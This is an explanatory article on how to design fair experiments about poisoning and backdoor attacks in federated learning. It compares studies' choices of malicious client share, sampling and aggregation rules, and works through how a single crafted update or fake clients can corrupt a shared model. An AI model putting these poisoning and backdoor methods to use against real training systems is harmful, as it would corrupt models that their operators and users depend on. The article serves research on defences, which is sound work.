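# How to Design Fair Experiments on Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning

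## What is a poisoning attack on federated learning, and what must an experiment on one specify?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the resulting parameter changes to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google has since used it for word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk.

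In federated learning, the server never sees the training data. This protects privacy, but it also means that a participant can train on doctored examples, or return numbers that no honest training would produce, and the server has no data to check them against. In a poisoning attack, a participant corrupts the shared model through what it contributes. Researchers have published dozens of attacks and defences, and they disagree about how serious the danger is, partly because they set up their experiments differently. The arithmetic of a single round of training shows why the set-up matters.

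### One round of training

Each participating device or organisation is a client, and N is the number of clients in the system. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a large survey by Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), divides a typical round into five steps. The server picks n clients from those that are eligible (a phone might have to be idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi). It sends them the current model. Each client trains that model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. The server combines the results. Finally, it uses the combined result to update the shared model, and the next round starts with a new draw of clients.

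What a client returns is its update: the parameters after local training minus the parameters it received. The server's method of combining updates is the aggregation rule. The standard one is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which takes a weighted mean:

w(new) = w(old) + η × Σ dₖΔₖ / Σ dₖ

Δₖ is the update from client k, and dₖ is the number of training samples that client holds. The server's learning rate, η, scales the step. Both sums run over only the n sampled clients, as in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). The algorithm in the original paper by McMahan's team sums over all clients, sampled or not, so anyone reimplementing FedAvg from that paper has to choose which clients to sum over.

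Suppose there are ten clients and a single parameter with the value 1.00, and η is 1. Nine honest clients each return +0.10, and the tenth, which is malicious, returns −0.50. If all ten count equally, the mean is (9 × 0.10 − 0.50) / 10 = 0.04, and the parameter moves to 1.04. With ten honest clients it would have reached 1.10, so the attacker has slowed training but not reversed it.

Weighting by dataset size can change that. Suppose the honest clients hold 100 samples each and the malicious one holds 500. Its weight rises from 10% to 500/1,400, about 36%, and the mean becomes (900 × 0.10 − 500 × 0.50) / 1,400, or roughly −0.11. The parameter now falls to 0.89 instead of rising, although the malicious client sent the same update. If that client held 20 samples, its weight would be about 2%, and the parameter would end near 1.09.

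The malicious client may not even need the 500 samples, because a server that cannot inspect the data has to rely on the dataset size the client reports. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for one family of poisoning attacks, therefore uses an unweighted FedAvg, which gives each of the n sampled clients a weight of 1/n, so a client gains nothing by lying about its dataset size.

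An attacker who can send any update is not limited to −0.50 either. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one malicious participant can force a weighted average to any value if it knows what the others are sending. The attacker subtracts the others' weighted contribution from the value it wants, then divides by its own weight. To pull the mean to −0.50 in the equal-weight example, the tenth client has to send −5.9. If it holds 500 of the 1,400 samples, −1.58 is enough. The weights therefore affect both how strong an attack is and how conspicuous it has to be, which matters a good deal once the server screens for outliers.

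### What the attacker is after, and what it controls

An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general. A backdoor attack is meant to cause one chosen error on inputs with a certain feature, called the trigger, without changing how the model handles other inputs. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The trained model then classifies any green car with the mark as a bird. The trigger can also be a natural property of the input. For example, the attacker might make the model misclassify all green cars, which doesn't require altering any pictures at test time.

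These goals require different measurements. The usual measure for backdoors is the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. For untargeted attacks, it is the loss of accuracy. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, call this loss attack impact and define it as the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round without an attack, minus the highest it reaches in any round with one. A perfect backdoor would have an attack impact of about zero, so a study that reports only overall accuracy could miss it.

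The boundary between targeted and untargeted attacks is not always firm. Avent and colleagues point out that an attack on a feature that occurs in every test input is in effect untargeted, whatever its designer intended.

The other division is by what the attacker manipulates. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training data, and the client then trains on it normally. A common version flips labels. In a ten-class problem, for example, class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker manipulates the training itself or the update that the client sends. Blanchard's construction above is model poisoning, and so is scaling up an update to outweigh the honest ones.

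Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning because training data can produce only certain updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that gradient 50, but an attacker who writes the update directly can put 50 there. Model poisoning is also harder, since the attacker must break into the device's software, whereas data poisoning only requires feeding the device bad examples. An experiment that gives both attackers the same number of clients therefore assumes that the model poisoner puts in considerably more effort.

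Authors classify some attacks differently. Dao and colleagues class the distributed backdoor attack, in which several clients each train on one fragment of a trigger, as data poisoning. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 15 attacks and 17 defences, classes it as a hybrid because its clients also scale up their updates. Tables that compare "data poisoning" with "model poisoning" may therefore group attacks differently from one paper to the next.

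### Phones and hospitals

Federated systems come in two broad types, and a malicious client poses a very different threat in each. A cross-device system trains on phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues put typical populations at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 sampled per round and 500 to 10,000 rounds until the model converges. Most participating devices take part only once. A cross-silo system links perhaps two to a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which are almost always available and usually all take part in every round.

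Suppose an attacker controls one phone among ten million, and the server samples 1,000 phones per round for 2,000 rounds. The expected number of times the server samples that phone is 1,000 × 2,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.2, so the attacker will most likely never contribute an update. An attacker who controls one of twenty hospitals contributes an update in each of the 2,000 rounds, with a weight of 5% if the hospitals count equally.

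Hospitals are harder to take over than phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning implausible in cross-silo systems because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software. That lower likelihood does not reduce the damage one compromised hospital could do. Because the two settings differ, an experiment with 50 clients, all of them present in every round, is weak evidence about attacks on systems of phones.

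### Rules that resist outliers

Most proposed defences replace the mean with an aggregation rule that limits the effect of unusual updates. A few of these robust rules appear in nearly every comparison.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the median and the trimmed mean, which both treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle value among the clients' updates. The trimmed mean drops a fixed fraction of the largest and of the smallest values, then averages the rest. If nine clients send an update of +0.10 and one sends −5.9, both methods return +0.10, so the attack has no effect.

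Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, keeps one client's entire update and discards the others. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of malicious clients the method is set to withstand, and it selects the update with the lowest total. The theoretical guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so with ten clients it covers at most three malicious ones. Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the updates it picks, which makes it much more accurate because it discards fewer honest updates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Shejwalkar and colleagues report that accuracy with no attacker is 46.9% for Krum, 86.2% for Multi-Krum and 86.6% for plain averaging.

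Norm bounding is much simpler. The server scales down any update whose overall size exceeds a threshold, then averages as usual. With a threshold of 0.20 in the running example, the update of −5.9 shrinks to −0.20 and the mean is 0.07, so the attacker keeps a little influence.

RFA (robust federated aggregation) uses an approximation of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to updates that point in very similar directions, on the assumption that malicious clients resemble one another. Robust learning rate compares the signs of the clients' updates for each parameter and reverses the server's step for that parameter if too few agree.

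The one-parameter example makes all of these rules look better than they are, because real honest clients never agree so closely. People have different handwriting and take different photographs, so their updates spread out, and a malicious update can sit inside that spread. Several rules also require the experimenter to set a trimming fraction, a threshold or a value for f. When Dao and colleagues test Multi-Krum as a detector of malicious updates, they tell the server how many there are in each round. No real server would have that information, so the result shows the rule at its best.

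### What an experiment has to fix

Besides N and n, an experiment must specify the malicious share M, the fraction of all N clients that the attacker controls. The round share, the fraction of the n sampled clients that are malicious in a given round, can differ from M. If M is 10% and the server samples ten clients at random, a round has one malicious client on average, but some rounds will have none and others two or three.

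The experimenter also sets the poisoned-data ratio p, the fraction of a malicious client's own samples that are poisoned. They choose the rounds in which malicious clients may act (the attack window) and whether those clients enter a round by the same random draw as everyone else or on a schedule set by the simulation. Finally, they decide whether to measure success during the attack, at its end, or long after it stops.

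Two backdoor studies made very different but reasonable choices. Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from EMNIST, grouped by writer, and tried to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. Dao and colleagues used CIFAR-10, with a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger in their basic attack.

| Choice | Sun and colleagues | Dao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the system, N | 3,383 | 100 |
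| Clients per round, n | 30 | 10 |
| Malicious share, M | 3.3% or 0.33% | 10% |
| Poisoned data | about 300 mislabelled digits, alongside clean ones | 20 of every 64 samples in a batch (p ≈ 31%) |
| Poisoned rounds | every round or every tenth, in the main tests | any round in a 300-round window when a malicious client is sampled |
| Sampling of malicious clients | mainly a fixed schedule | random |
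| When success is measured | round by round | average of the window's last 30 rounds, then 300 rounds more |
| FedAvg weights | dataset size | equal |

The two studies differ in every row. Neither set of choices is careless, but comparing their success rates would not show which attack is stronger. Settings also vary within a single benchmark. For its language tasks, BackFed shortens the attack window to 200 rounds and has malicious clients poison all of their samples.

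Dao and colleagues built BackFed because they found this problem throughout the literature on backdoors. The papers they catalogued differ in the number of attackers, the malicious share, the poisoned-data ratio, the rounds in which poisoning happens, and how clients are selected. They also differ in the learning rates, the number of local training passes, and how unevenly the data is spread across clients. Researchers often control this unevenness with a parameter called α, where a smaller value means that clients' data differ more. The catalogued papers set α to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9.

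Experiments on poisoning attacks do not all use the same baseline. Of the papers that Dao and colleagues cite on this point, two use FedAvg weighted by dataset size and three use the unweighted version. In the catalogue, the three papers with unweighted averaging are also the three that test one-shot poisoning, where malicious updates enter in a single round. In the two with weighted averaging, a malicious client appears at fixed intervals. If results from the two groups differ, the published figures alone cannot show whether the weighting or the timing caused the difference.

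An experiment must also specify whether all malicious clients train on the same poisoned dataset or each has its own. Papers rarely mention this, but Dao and colleagues found that it strongly affects how well model-poisoning attacks work and how long their backdoors last.

Some of the discrepancies are bugs. The released code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger during training, let poisoned inputs take values between −2 and 2. According to Dao and colleagues, only values between 0 and 1 are possible. When they corrected this, the attack became significantly weaker. They also report that the evaluation of Neurotoxin, an attack designed to make backdoors last, used the same data to train and test the backdoor.

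Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the wider field, including untargeted attacks. They find that most studies test attacks and defences in isolation, with inconsistent configurations. A benchmark can standardise settings without ensuring that they are appropriate. Dao and colleagues concede that a fixed population of 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, may not carry over to real deployments.

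Inconsistent settings sometimes reverse results rather than just shifting them by a few points. The paper that introduced the distributed backdoor attack reported that it was more effective than giving every malicious client the whole trigger. Dao and colleagues found it less effective when malicious clients entered rounds at random, but it improved when they grouped these clients together, as in the original experiment.

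Results on plain averaging seem to conflict even more sharply. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious participant can wreck it, and later work took this to mean that FedAvg is indefensible without a robust rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that FedAvg holds up well in large cross-device systems because, when the share of malicious clients is realistic, most rounds include none. Both results are correct for their settings, which differ only in N, n, M and which clients are sampled.

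Experimenters need to know which of these choices can change a conclusion, by turning a dangerous attack into a harmless one or reversing the ranking of two defences, and which they can safely settle by convention.

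## What share of clients should be malicious?

Published experiments set the malicious share M anywhere from 0.01% to 50%, and high values are still common. *FIDELIS* (2025), a blockchain-based defence, tests its detector with 25% and then 45% of clients malicious. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), a defence for networks of connected devices, uses a fixed attack rate of 50%. Shares described as "realistic" also vary widely. In *BadSampler* (2024), Liu, Wang and Yuan say that they follow production settings and allow M up to 10%. Their attack works through the choice of training data, and Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit for data poisoning at 0.1%.

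### What it costs to control a client

Shejwalkar and colleagues surveyed earlier work on untargeted attacks, in which experiments typically had 50 to 100 clients, all present in every round, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. For cross-device systems, they argue that at most 0.1% of clients should be malicious with data poisoning and 0.01% with model poisoning. The second limit is lower because a model poisoner has to break into every device it uses.

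The paper's argument is mostly about money. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would control 250 million phones. At the paper's price of roughly $25 per phone, that would cost more than $6 billion, not counting the cost of breaking into the operating systems. A share of 0.01% would be 100,000 phones and cost $2.5 million.

The attacker could instead rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to stay hidden from antimalware services and Android's own abuse checks, and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the target app changes. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing login details. An insider at the app's developer might more easily control 10% or more of the clients, but could probably also control the server,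 which these experiments assume is honest.

The limits are expert estimates, drawn from surveys of federated learning and discussions among practitioners. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google, which gave them a good view of one large deployment. But the limits aren't based on a count of hijacked phones, so an experimenter should treat 0.01% and 0.1% as order-of-magnitude estimates and also test shares ten times higher.

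The estimates also depend on the operator keeping fake accounts out. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, and argue that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. The advice is sensible, but some providers won't have followed it.

### Accuracy at 0.01% and 0.1%

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these shares on three datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, and the team split each writer's data among ten clients, for 34,000 in total. They divided CIFAR-10 among 1,000 clients and Purchase, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, among 5,000. The server sampled 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. Training lasted 1,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 500 on the other two.

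The introduction to their paper gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, M = 0.1% | Model poisoning, M = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST losses differ between the introduction and the results section. In the results section, data poisoning lowers accuracy by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2, from a starting accuracy of 82.3%. In the introduction, data poisoning lowers it by 2 points and model poisoning by 10, which makes model poisoning the more damaging attack. The starting accuracy for Purchase is also inconsistent, at 85.4% in the introduction and 81.2% in the appendix. It is unclear from the text which figures are right, so anyone citing the FEMNIST result should give both versions.

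It matters which is correct. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in production, but the same paper calls a drop from 85% to 78–82% significant for a production system. By that standard, a 10-point loss is serious.

Their measure of attack impact also understates the damage from model poisoning. Against plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by an enormous constant, such as 10²⁰, and a single such update stops the model from learning any more. In the FEMNIST experiment, the server makes 25,000 client selections, 50 in each of 500 rounds. At M = 0.01%, it should pick a malicious client two or three times, the first at around round 200 on average. But attack impact is based on the highest accuracy in any round, so whatever the model learned before the first malicious update still counts. A run could end with a useless model and a recorded accuracy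 loss of only a few points. An operator who kept earlier versions of the model could go back to the best one, but otherwise would be left with the useless one.

Robust rules did much better. At these shares, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point on any of the three datasets when the server used norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran training for 5,000 rounds with M at 0.1%, to check whether slow poisoning would eventually work. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. For a large system of phones that keeps fake accounts out, a rule that needs little computation, such as norm bounding, seems to be enough against the untargeted attacks they tried.

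However, losses this close to zero cannot show which of the three rules is best. The differences appear only at much higher shares. When M is 10%, the trimmed mean, which in theory withstands malicious shares of up to 25%, loses more accuracy on FEMNIST than norm bounding does.

None of these accuracy figures carry over to backdoors, because a backdoor has to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack, even on an unprotected system. A study of backdoors can use their range for M, since controlling a phone costs the same whatever the attacker wants, but it needs its own measurements within that range.

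### A test with 342,477 clients

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise in a much larger system. The researchers trained a language model on posts from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and treated each of its 342,477 users as a client. The server sampled 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds and combined their updates by plain averaging. An untargeted model-poisoning attack did serious damage with M at 20%, and less as they lowered M.

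The paper says in one sentence that the attack has no effect below 5%, and a few lines later that it has none below 2%. The safe reading is that the experiments showed no effect below 2%, and that the effect between 2% and 5% is unclear.

Even 2% is 200 times the share at which the earlier study found losses from model poisoning. Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers should use datasets designed for federated learning, but the two studies differ in more than their datasets. At M = 1%, this system would receive about 750 malicious updates during training, and Blanchard and colleagues proved that one can move a plain average anywhere. If 750 do no harm, part of the reason must be how the attack scales its updates or what the server does with the average. Khan and colleagues used an attack that reverses the direction of the average honest update, and their server applied the average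 with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by a running measure of recent step sizes. This limits how far one huge update can move the model. The experiment is good evidence that this attack needs a share of several percent in this system, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe at 1% against every attack.

### Fake clients

The cost argument changes if an attacker can create fake clients instead of taking over real ones. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) proposed the first model-poisoning attack based on fake clients, because they too thought it unrealistic to control a large fraction of genuine devices in a system with millions. Their fake clients have no training data and send updates that pull the shared model towards a model the attacker chose for its poor accuracy.

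*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) argues that much of the confusion over M comes from mixing these two threats. One line of research assumes the attacker compromises less than 1% of real clients, and the other assumes it adds more than 10% fake clients. Houmansadr also co-wrote the study that argued for tiny shares, and the two papers are consistent. Gboard and Siri have protections that keep out large numbers of fake clients. An app built on insecure third-party software may not, and a system that learns from social-media accounts could admit many fake clients.

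Mozaffari and colleagues also put prices on the two kinds of client. They assume that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred has the target app, along with real data. An attacker who needs compromised clients must then buy 100 devices to get one, while any device can run a fake client. In their CIFAR-10 experiment there were 1,000 clients to begin with, of which the server sampled 25 per round and took the median of their updates. With M at 20%, they found:

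| Attacker's clients | Cost | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.78% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.49% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61% |

Guessing would score about 10% on this task, so the last three attacks destroy the model. The mixed attackers use data from their few compromised clients to generate synthetic training data for their fake clients. They do nearly as much damage as 200 compromised clients, for at most a fortieth of the price. The two pure strategies also differ widely at M = 10%, where $10,000 spent on 100 compromised clients lowers accuracy to 33.10% and $112 spent on fake clients lowers it to 49.04%.

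The prices are assumptions, and $1 per hijacked device is far below $25 per phone. They were also applied to a system of only 1,000 clients. In a system with 10 million genuine clients, a 10% share would cost $100 million with compromised clients and about $1.1 million with fake ones at the same prices. A percentage alone doesn't show this, so an experiment should report how many malicious clients its M would imply in the system it is meant to represent.

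Fake clients also change how to calculate M. A compromised client replaces an honest one, but a fake client enlarges the population, so if F fake clients join G genuine ones, M = F / (G + F). Adding 100 fakes to 1,000 genuine clients gives 9.1%, which is why Mozaffari and colleagues needed 112 to reach 10%. Reaching 50% would take 1,000 fakes. Compromising clients also removes honest data, while adding fakes does not. If an attacker compromises 10% of 1,000 clients, 900 honest datasets remain, but with 10% fakes all 1,000 do. Part of the accuracy lost to compromised clients may therefore come from the missing honest data. A run that simply removes those clients would show how much.

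### Other reasons to test large shares

A robust aggregation rule often comes with a guarantee that it withstands up to a certain number of malicious updates, whatever they contain. With 50 updates per round, for example, Krum's guarantee covers at most 23 malicious ones. Testing Krum with 0.1% malicious clients would show almost nothing about this guarantee, because most rounds would contain no malicious updates. The experimenter has to test numbers of malicious updates near and above the limit, regardless of how likely such an attacker is.

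Large shares are also unavoidable in small cross-silo systems. If four hospitals train a model together, one malicious hospital is 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning by such members implausible, but an experiment that studies it in this setting cannot use a smaller nonzero share.

They did test data poisoning in a cross-silo system where each of 50 organisations collected data from many users, but M there was the share of users who supplied poisoned data. The attacks had negligible effect, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. That result applies to honest banks with some malicious customers. It does not cover banks that are themselves malicious, or whose whole training set an intruder has altered. To test those cases, M has to be the share of such banks.

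The last reason to use a large share is to make results comparable with earlier studies. Khan and colleagues think 20% is impractical in large systems, but they use it in most of their experiments because earlier studies did. A new defence tested only at 0.1% could not be compared with those results. But Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) note in *XFED* that attacks in previous research typically needed around 20% of clients to succeed. If researchers settled on 20% because attacks work at that share, a benchmark that uses it will make federated learning look fragile.

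### From 1% to 30%

Mouri and colleagues varied M from 1% to 30% for several attacks and defences. In their own attack, XFED, malicious clients never communicate with one another. Each one trains honestly, then pushes its update in the opposite direction, by an amount meant to fall within the normal variation between clients. In the cross-device version of the experiment, 10,000 clients trained on Purchase and the server sampled 100 per round.

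One of the defences was SignGuard, which groups updates by their proportions of positive, negative and zero values and averages the largest group. Without an attack, the model reached about 75% accuracy. It lost 22.47 points with 5% of clients malicious and 73.22 points with 20% (72.82 in the results table). The model therefore still got about half of its answers right at 5% but almost none at 20%, so a study's conclusion about how well the system withstands the attack would depend on which share it tested.

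The sweep also shows how the choice of M can affect a comparison between attacks. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, where all 100 clients took part in every round, XFED broke five defences with only 5% of clients malicious. According to Mouri and colleagues, existing attacks did not do the same until 20% of clients were malicious. Testing only at 20% would have hidden much of XFED's advantage.

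Damage doesn't always grow with M, either. FoolsGold, the rule that penalises similar updates, did badly with few attackers, improved as their number grew, and got worse again at the highest shares. Testing it only in the middle of the range would have made it look like a good defence.

Mouri and colleagues say they disagree with the earlier conclusion that plain averaging is enough to protect real systems, but their experiments don't really test it, so both sets of results can easily be true. The lowest share of malicious clients they tried, 1%, is a hundred times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for model poisoning. With 5% of clients malicious, the Purchase system receives about 2,500 malicious updates over its 500 rounds, compared with two or three in the FEMNIST experiment at 0.01%.

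They disagree about how many phones an attacker can infect. Mouri and colleagues argue that malware could spread through malicious apps or corrupted updates and then act on each device alone, with no botnet to maintain. They cite malware such as Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones. Working without coordination removes some of the running costs and makes detection less likely. But making 20% of clients malicious still requires infecting 20% of an app's users, and examples of stealthy malware don't show that this is feasible. For now, the case for tiny shares of compromised phones seems stronger, though it depends on cost estimates that nobody has checked against real infections.

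### Why 100 clients cannot stand for 0.1%

Many experiments simulate 100 clients, so the smallest nonzero malicious share they can test is one client, or 1%. That is ten times the proposed limit for data poisoning (0.1%) and a hundred times the limit for model poisoning (0.01%).

Some of the results above have the same problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Shejwalkar and colleagues, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is also a tenth of a client, and on Purchase it is half of one. A fixed group of malicious clients cannot be that small. One way to simulate such a share is to make each update in a round malicious with a probability of 0.0001. On CIFAR-10 this would produce an average of 2.5 malicious updates per run, about as many as in a much larger population with the same M. This method reproduces how often malicious updates arrive, but not the attacker's particular devices or their data, so experimenters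 who use it should say so.

One malicious client is barely enough, because the result then depends on which data that client happens to hold. When Mozaffari and colleagues compromised a single CIFAR-10 client out of 1,000, it had one picture of an airplane and no examples of three of the ten classes. To have k malicious clients at a share of M, a simulation needs N = k / M clients, so ten malicious clients at 0.01% require 100,000 in total. CIFAR-10 is too small for this because it has only 50,000 training pictures, or half a picture per client. StackOverflow is large enough, since 0.01% of its users is 34 people.

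Keeping M constant also doesn't make a small simulation equivalent to a large one. Mouri and colleagues ran their attack on Purchase with 20% malicious clients in two systems where the server received 100 updates per round. Multi-Krum lost 17.48 points when the same 100 clients took part in every round, and 40.22 points when the server drew 100 from a population of 10,000. The researchers attribute differences of this kind mainly to random sampling, which makes the number of attackers vary from round to round. But each client also has far less data when the dataset is divided among 10,000 clients, so sampling may not explain the whole gap.

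### Matching the share to the question

The right M depends on what the experiment is meant to find out.

| Question | Shares to test |
|---|---|
| Can hijacked phones harm a large system that keeps fake accounts out? | 0.01% for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning, then at least ten times each |
| Can fake clients harm a system with weak identity checks? | About 1% to 30% or more, with fakes added to the population and the cost stated |
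| Can one member harm a group of hospitals or banks? | 1/N, then 2/N and so on if members might collude |
| Does a defence live up to its guarantee? | Shares up to the theoretical limit and just beyond it |
| How does a new method compare with earlier ones? | The share used in the earlier work, often 20%, alongside the shares that fit the intended system |

Most studies ask more than one of these questions, and a curve over M can answer several at once. It also helps because any single share may be too low or too high to separate two methods. At 0.1%, three robust rules all lose almost no accuracy. At 20%, XFED reduces several defences to near-chance accuracy, so a stronger attack could hardly do more damage. The useful comparisons are at shares somewhere in between, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

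A curve also shows the share of malicious clients at which a defence starts to fail, which is more useful to an operator than its accuracy at a single share. *FIDELIS* tests shares from 5% to 45% in steps of 10 points and reports that accuracy stays high up to 35%. An operator who expects at most 10% can see how much margin that leaves. If the experiment had stopped at 25%, the operator would not know the full margin.

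In a cross-device system, the plausible shares span several orders of magnitude, so evenly spaced points are a poor choice. A sequence such as 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% covers both sides of the dispute, provided the population is large enough for the lowest values. Everything else should stay fixed as the share varies, including the number of clients per round and the amount of poison each malicious client contributes. At the low end, each point needs repeated runs with different malicious clients, because the result may depend on which two or three are chosen.

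## How many malicious clients actually take part in a round?

When the server samples clients at random, the share of malicious clients in a round varies around M. This matters because one bad round can ruin a plain average, and a robust rule can fail when a round includes too many malicious clients.

### The arithmetic of a random draw

Suppose K of the N clients are malicious (so K = M × N), and the server draws n different clients at random. It could draw C(N, n) different groups, all equally likely, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A group with exactly k malicious clients combines k of the K malicious ones with n − k of the N − K honest ones. The probability of drawing such a group is therefore:

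P(k) = C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric distribution. For k = 0, with 100 clients of which ten are malicious, the first client drawn is honest with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99, and so on down to 81/91 for the tenth. The product is 0.33, so about a third of rounds contain no attacker.

| Malicious clients among the ten sampled | 10 of 100 malicious | 20 of 100 malicious |
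|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 40.8% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 31.8% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 20.9% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 5 or more | 0.07% | 2.5% |

Doubling M from 10% to 20% doubles the average number of malicious clients per round, but it makes rounds in which at least half the clients are malicious almost 40 times as common. Over 300 rounds, the length of BackFed's main attack window, the expected number of such rounds is seven or eight with M at 20% and 0.2 with M at 10%. More than four in five runs at 10% would have none.

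The standard deviation of the malicious share in a round is √[M(1 − M)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1)]. With N = 100, M = 10% and n = 10, that is 9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average share of 10%. If every client takes part in every round, as in most cross-silo systems, n equals N and the standard deviation is zero. If N is very large compared with n, the last factor is close to 1, so the population size has little effect, and the chance that a round has no malicious client is about (1 − M)ⁿ.

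With 50 clients per round drawn from a very large population, about 4.9% of rounds include a malicious client when M is 0.1%, and about 0.5% when M is 0.01%. Over many rounds, the malicious share of the updates is still M on average, the same as in the population. Sampling concentrates the malicious updates in a few rounds and leaves the rest clean.

All of this assumes that every client is equally likely to be selected. An attacker could keep its phones idle, charging and on wi-fi all day, so they are eligible more often than honest ones and enter more rounds than M implies. An experimenter could simulate this by giving malicious clients a higher chance of selection, but would have to justify how much higher.

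### Unlucky rounds and robust rules

A robust rule's guarantee holds only up to a certain number of malicious updates per round, so a system can be within the limit on average and still exceed it in some rounds. With ten clients per round and M at 20%, the average round has two malicious clients, but 11% of rounds (about 33 in 300) exceed Krum's limit of three. Even with M at 10%, the chance that at least one of 300 rounds exceeds the limit is 92%.

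For the trimmed mean, the limit depends on how many values the experimenter chooses to discard. An experimenter who expects M to be 20% might drop the two highest and two lowest of ten values. About 32% of rounds would then contain more malicious clients than the rule can discard from one end. Sampling more clients doesn't solve this if the experimenter still sets the rule for the average number of malicious clients. With M at 20% and 100 clients drawn from 10,000, 44% of rounds have more than 20 malicious clients. This might partly explain why Mouri and colleagues found that Multi-Krum did much worse in that system than when the same 100 clients took part in every round.

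A defence can still work in a round that exceeds its guarantee. Dao and colleagues tested Krum on CIFAR-10 with M at 10%, so two or three of the 300 attack rounds should have had four or more malicious clients. With a fixed pixel trigger, the ASR averaged only 5.1% over the last 30 rounds of the window and never rose above 20.2%.

The median did badly in the same test, and unlucky rounds cannot explain it. At that share, malicious clients hardly ever make up half of a round, yet the ASR averaged 59.5%, about the same as the 58.2% under plain averaging. Dao and colleagues attribute this to the malicious updates being only subtly different from honest ones. To tell whether a defense failed because of unlucky rounds or because of subtle updates, an experimenter should record how many malicious clients were in each round and check whether the damage is concentrated in rounds with many of them.

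Some set-ups avoid the problem of unlucky rounds by assuming that the server knows how many malicious clients are in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues define Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean in terms of this number, m. If a simulation supplies the true m, the trimmed mean discards exactly as many values as it needs to. With M at 0.1% and 50 clients per round, it discards nothing in about 95% of rounds, so it loses almost no accuracy. A real server would have to fix m in advance, and would be exposed in unlucky rounds if it guessed low or throw away honest updates in all the others if it guessed high.

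### Random, fixed-frequency and forced participation

Many simulations schedule the malicious clients instead of drawing them at random. In fixed-frequency participation, one malicious client takes part at regular intervals, such as every tenth round. In forced participation, a chosen group of malicious clients takes part in every round of the attack window, or in every round when it attacks.

The comparison between random and fixed-frequency participation goes back to Sun and colleagues. To make it fair, they matched the average number of malicious appearances by setting the interval between attacks to

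f = 1 / (M × n)

With their 30 clients per round, M = 3.3% means one attacker in every round, and M = 0.33% means one every ten rounds. They found that the two kinds of participation behaved similarly, though fixed frequency was slightly more effective. The share of malicious clients made a much larger difference, and the backdoor weakened as M fell below 1%.

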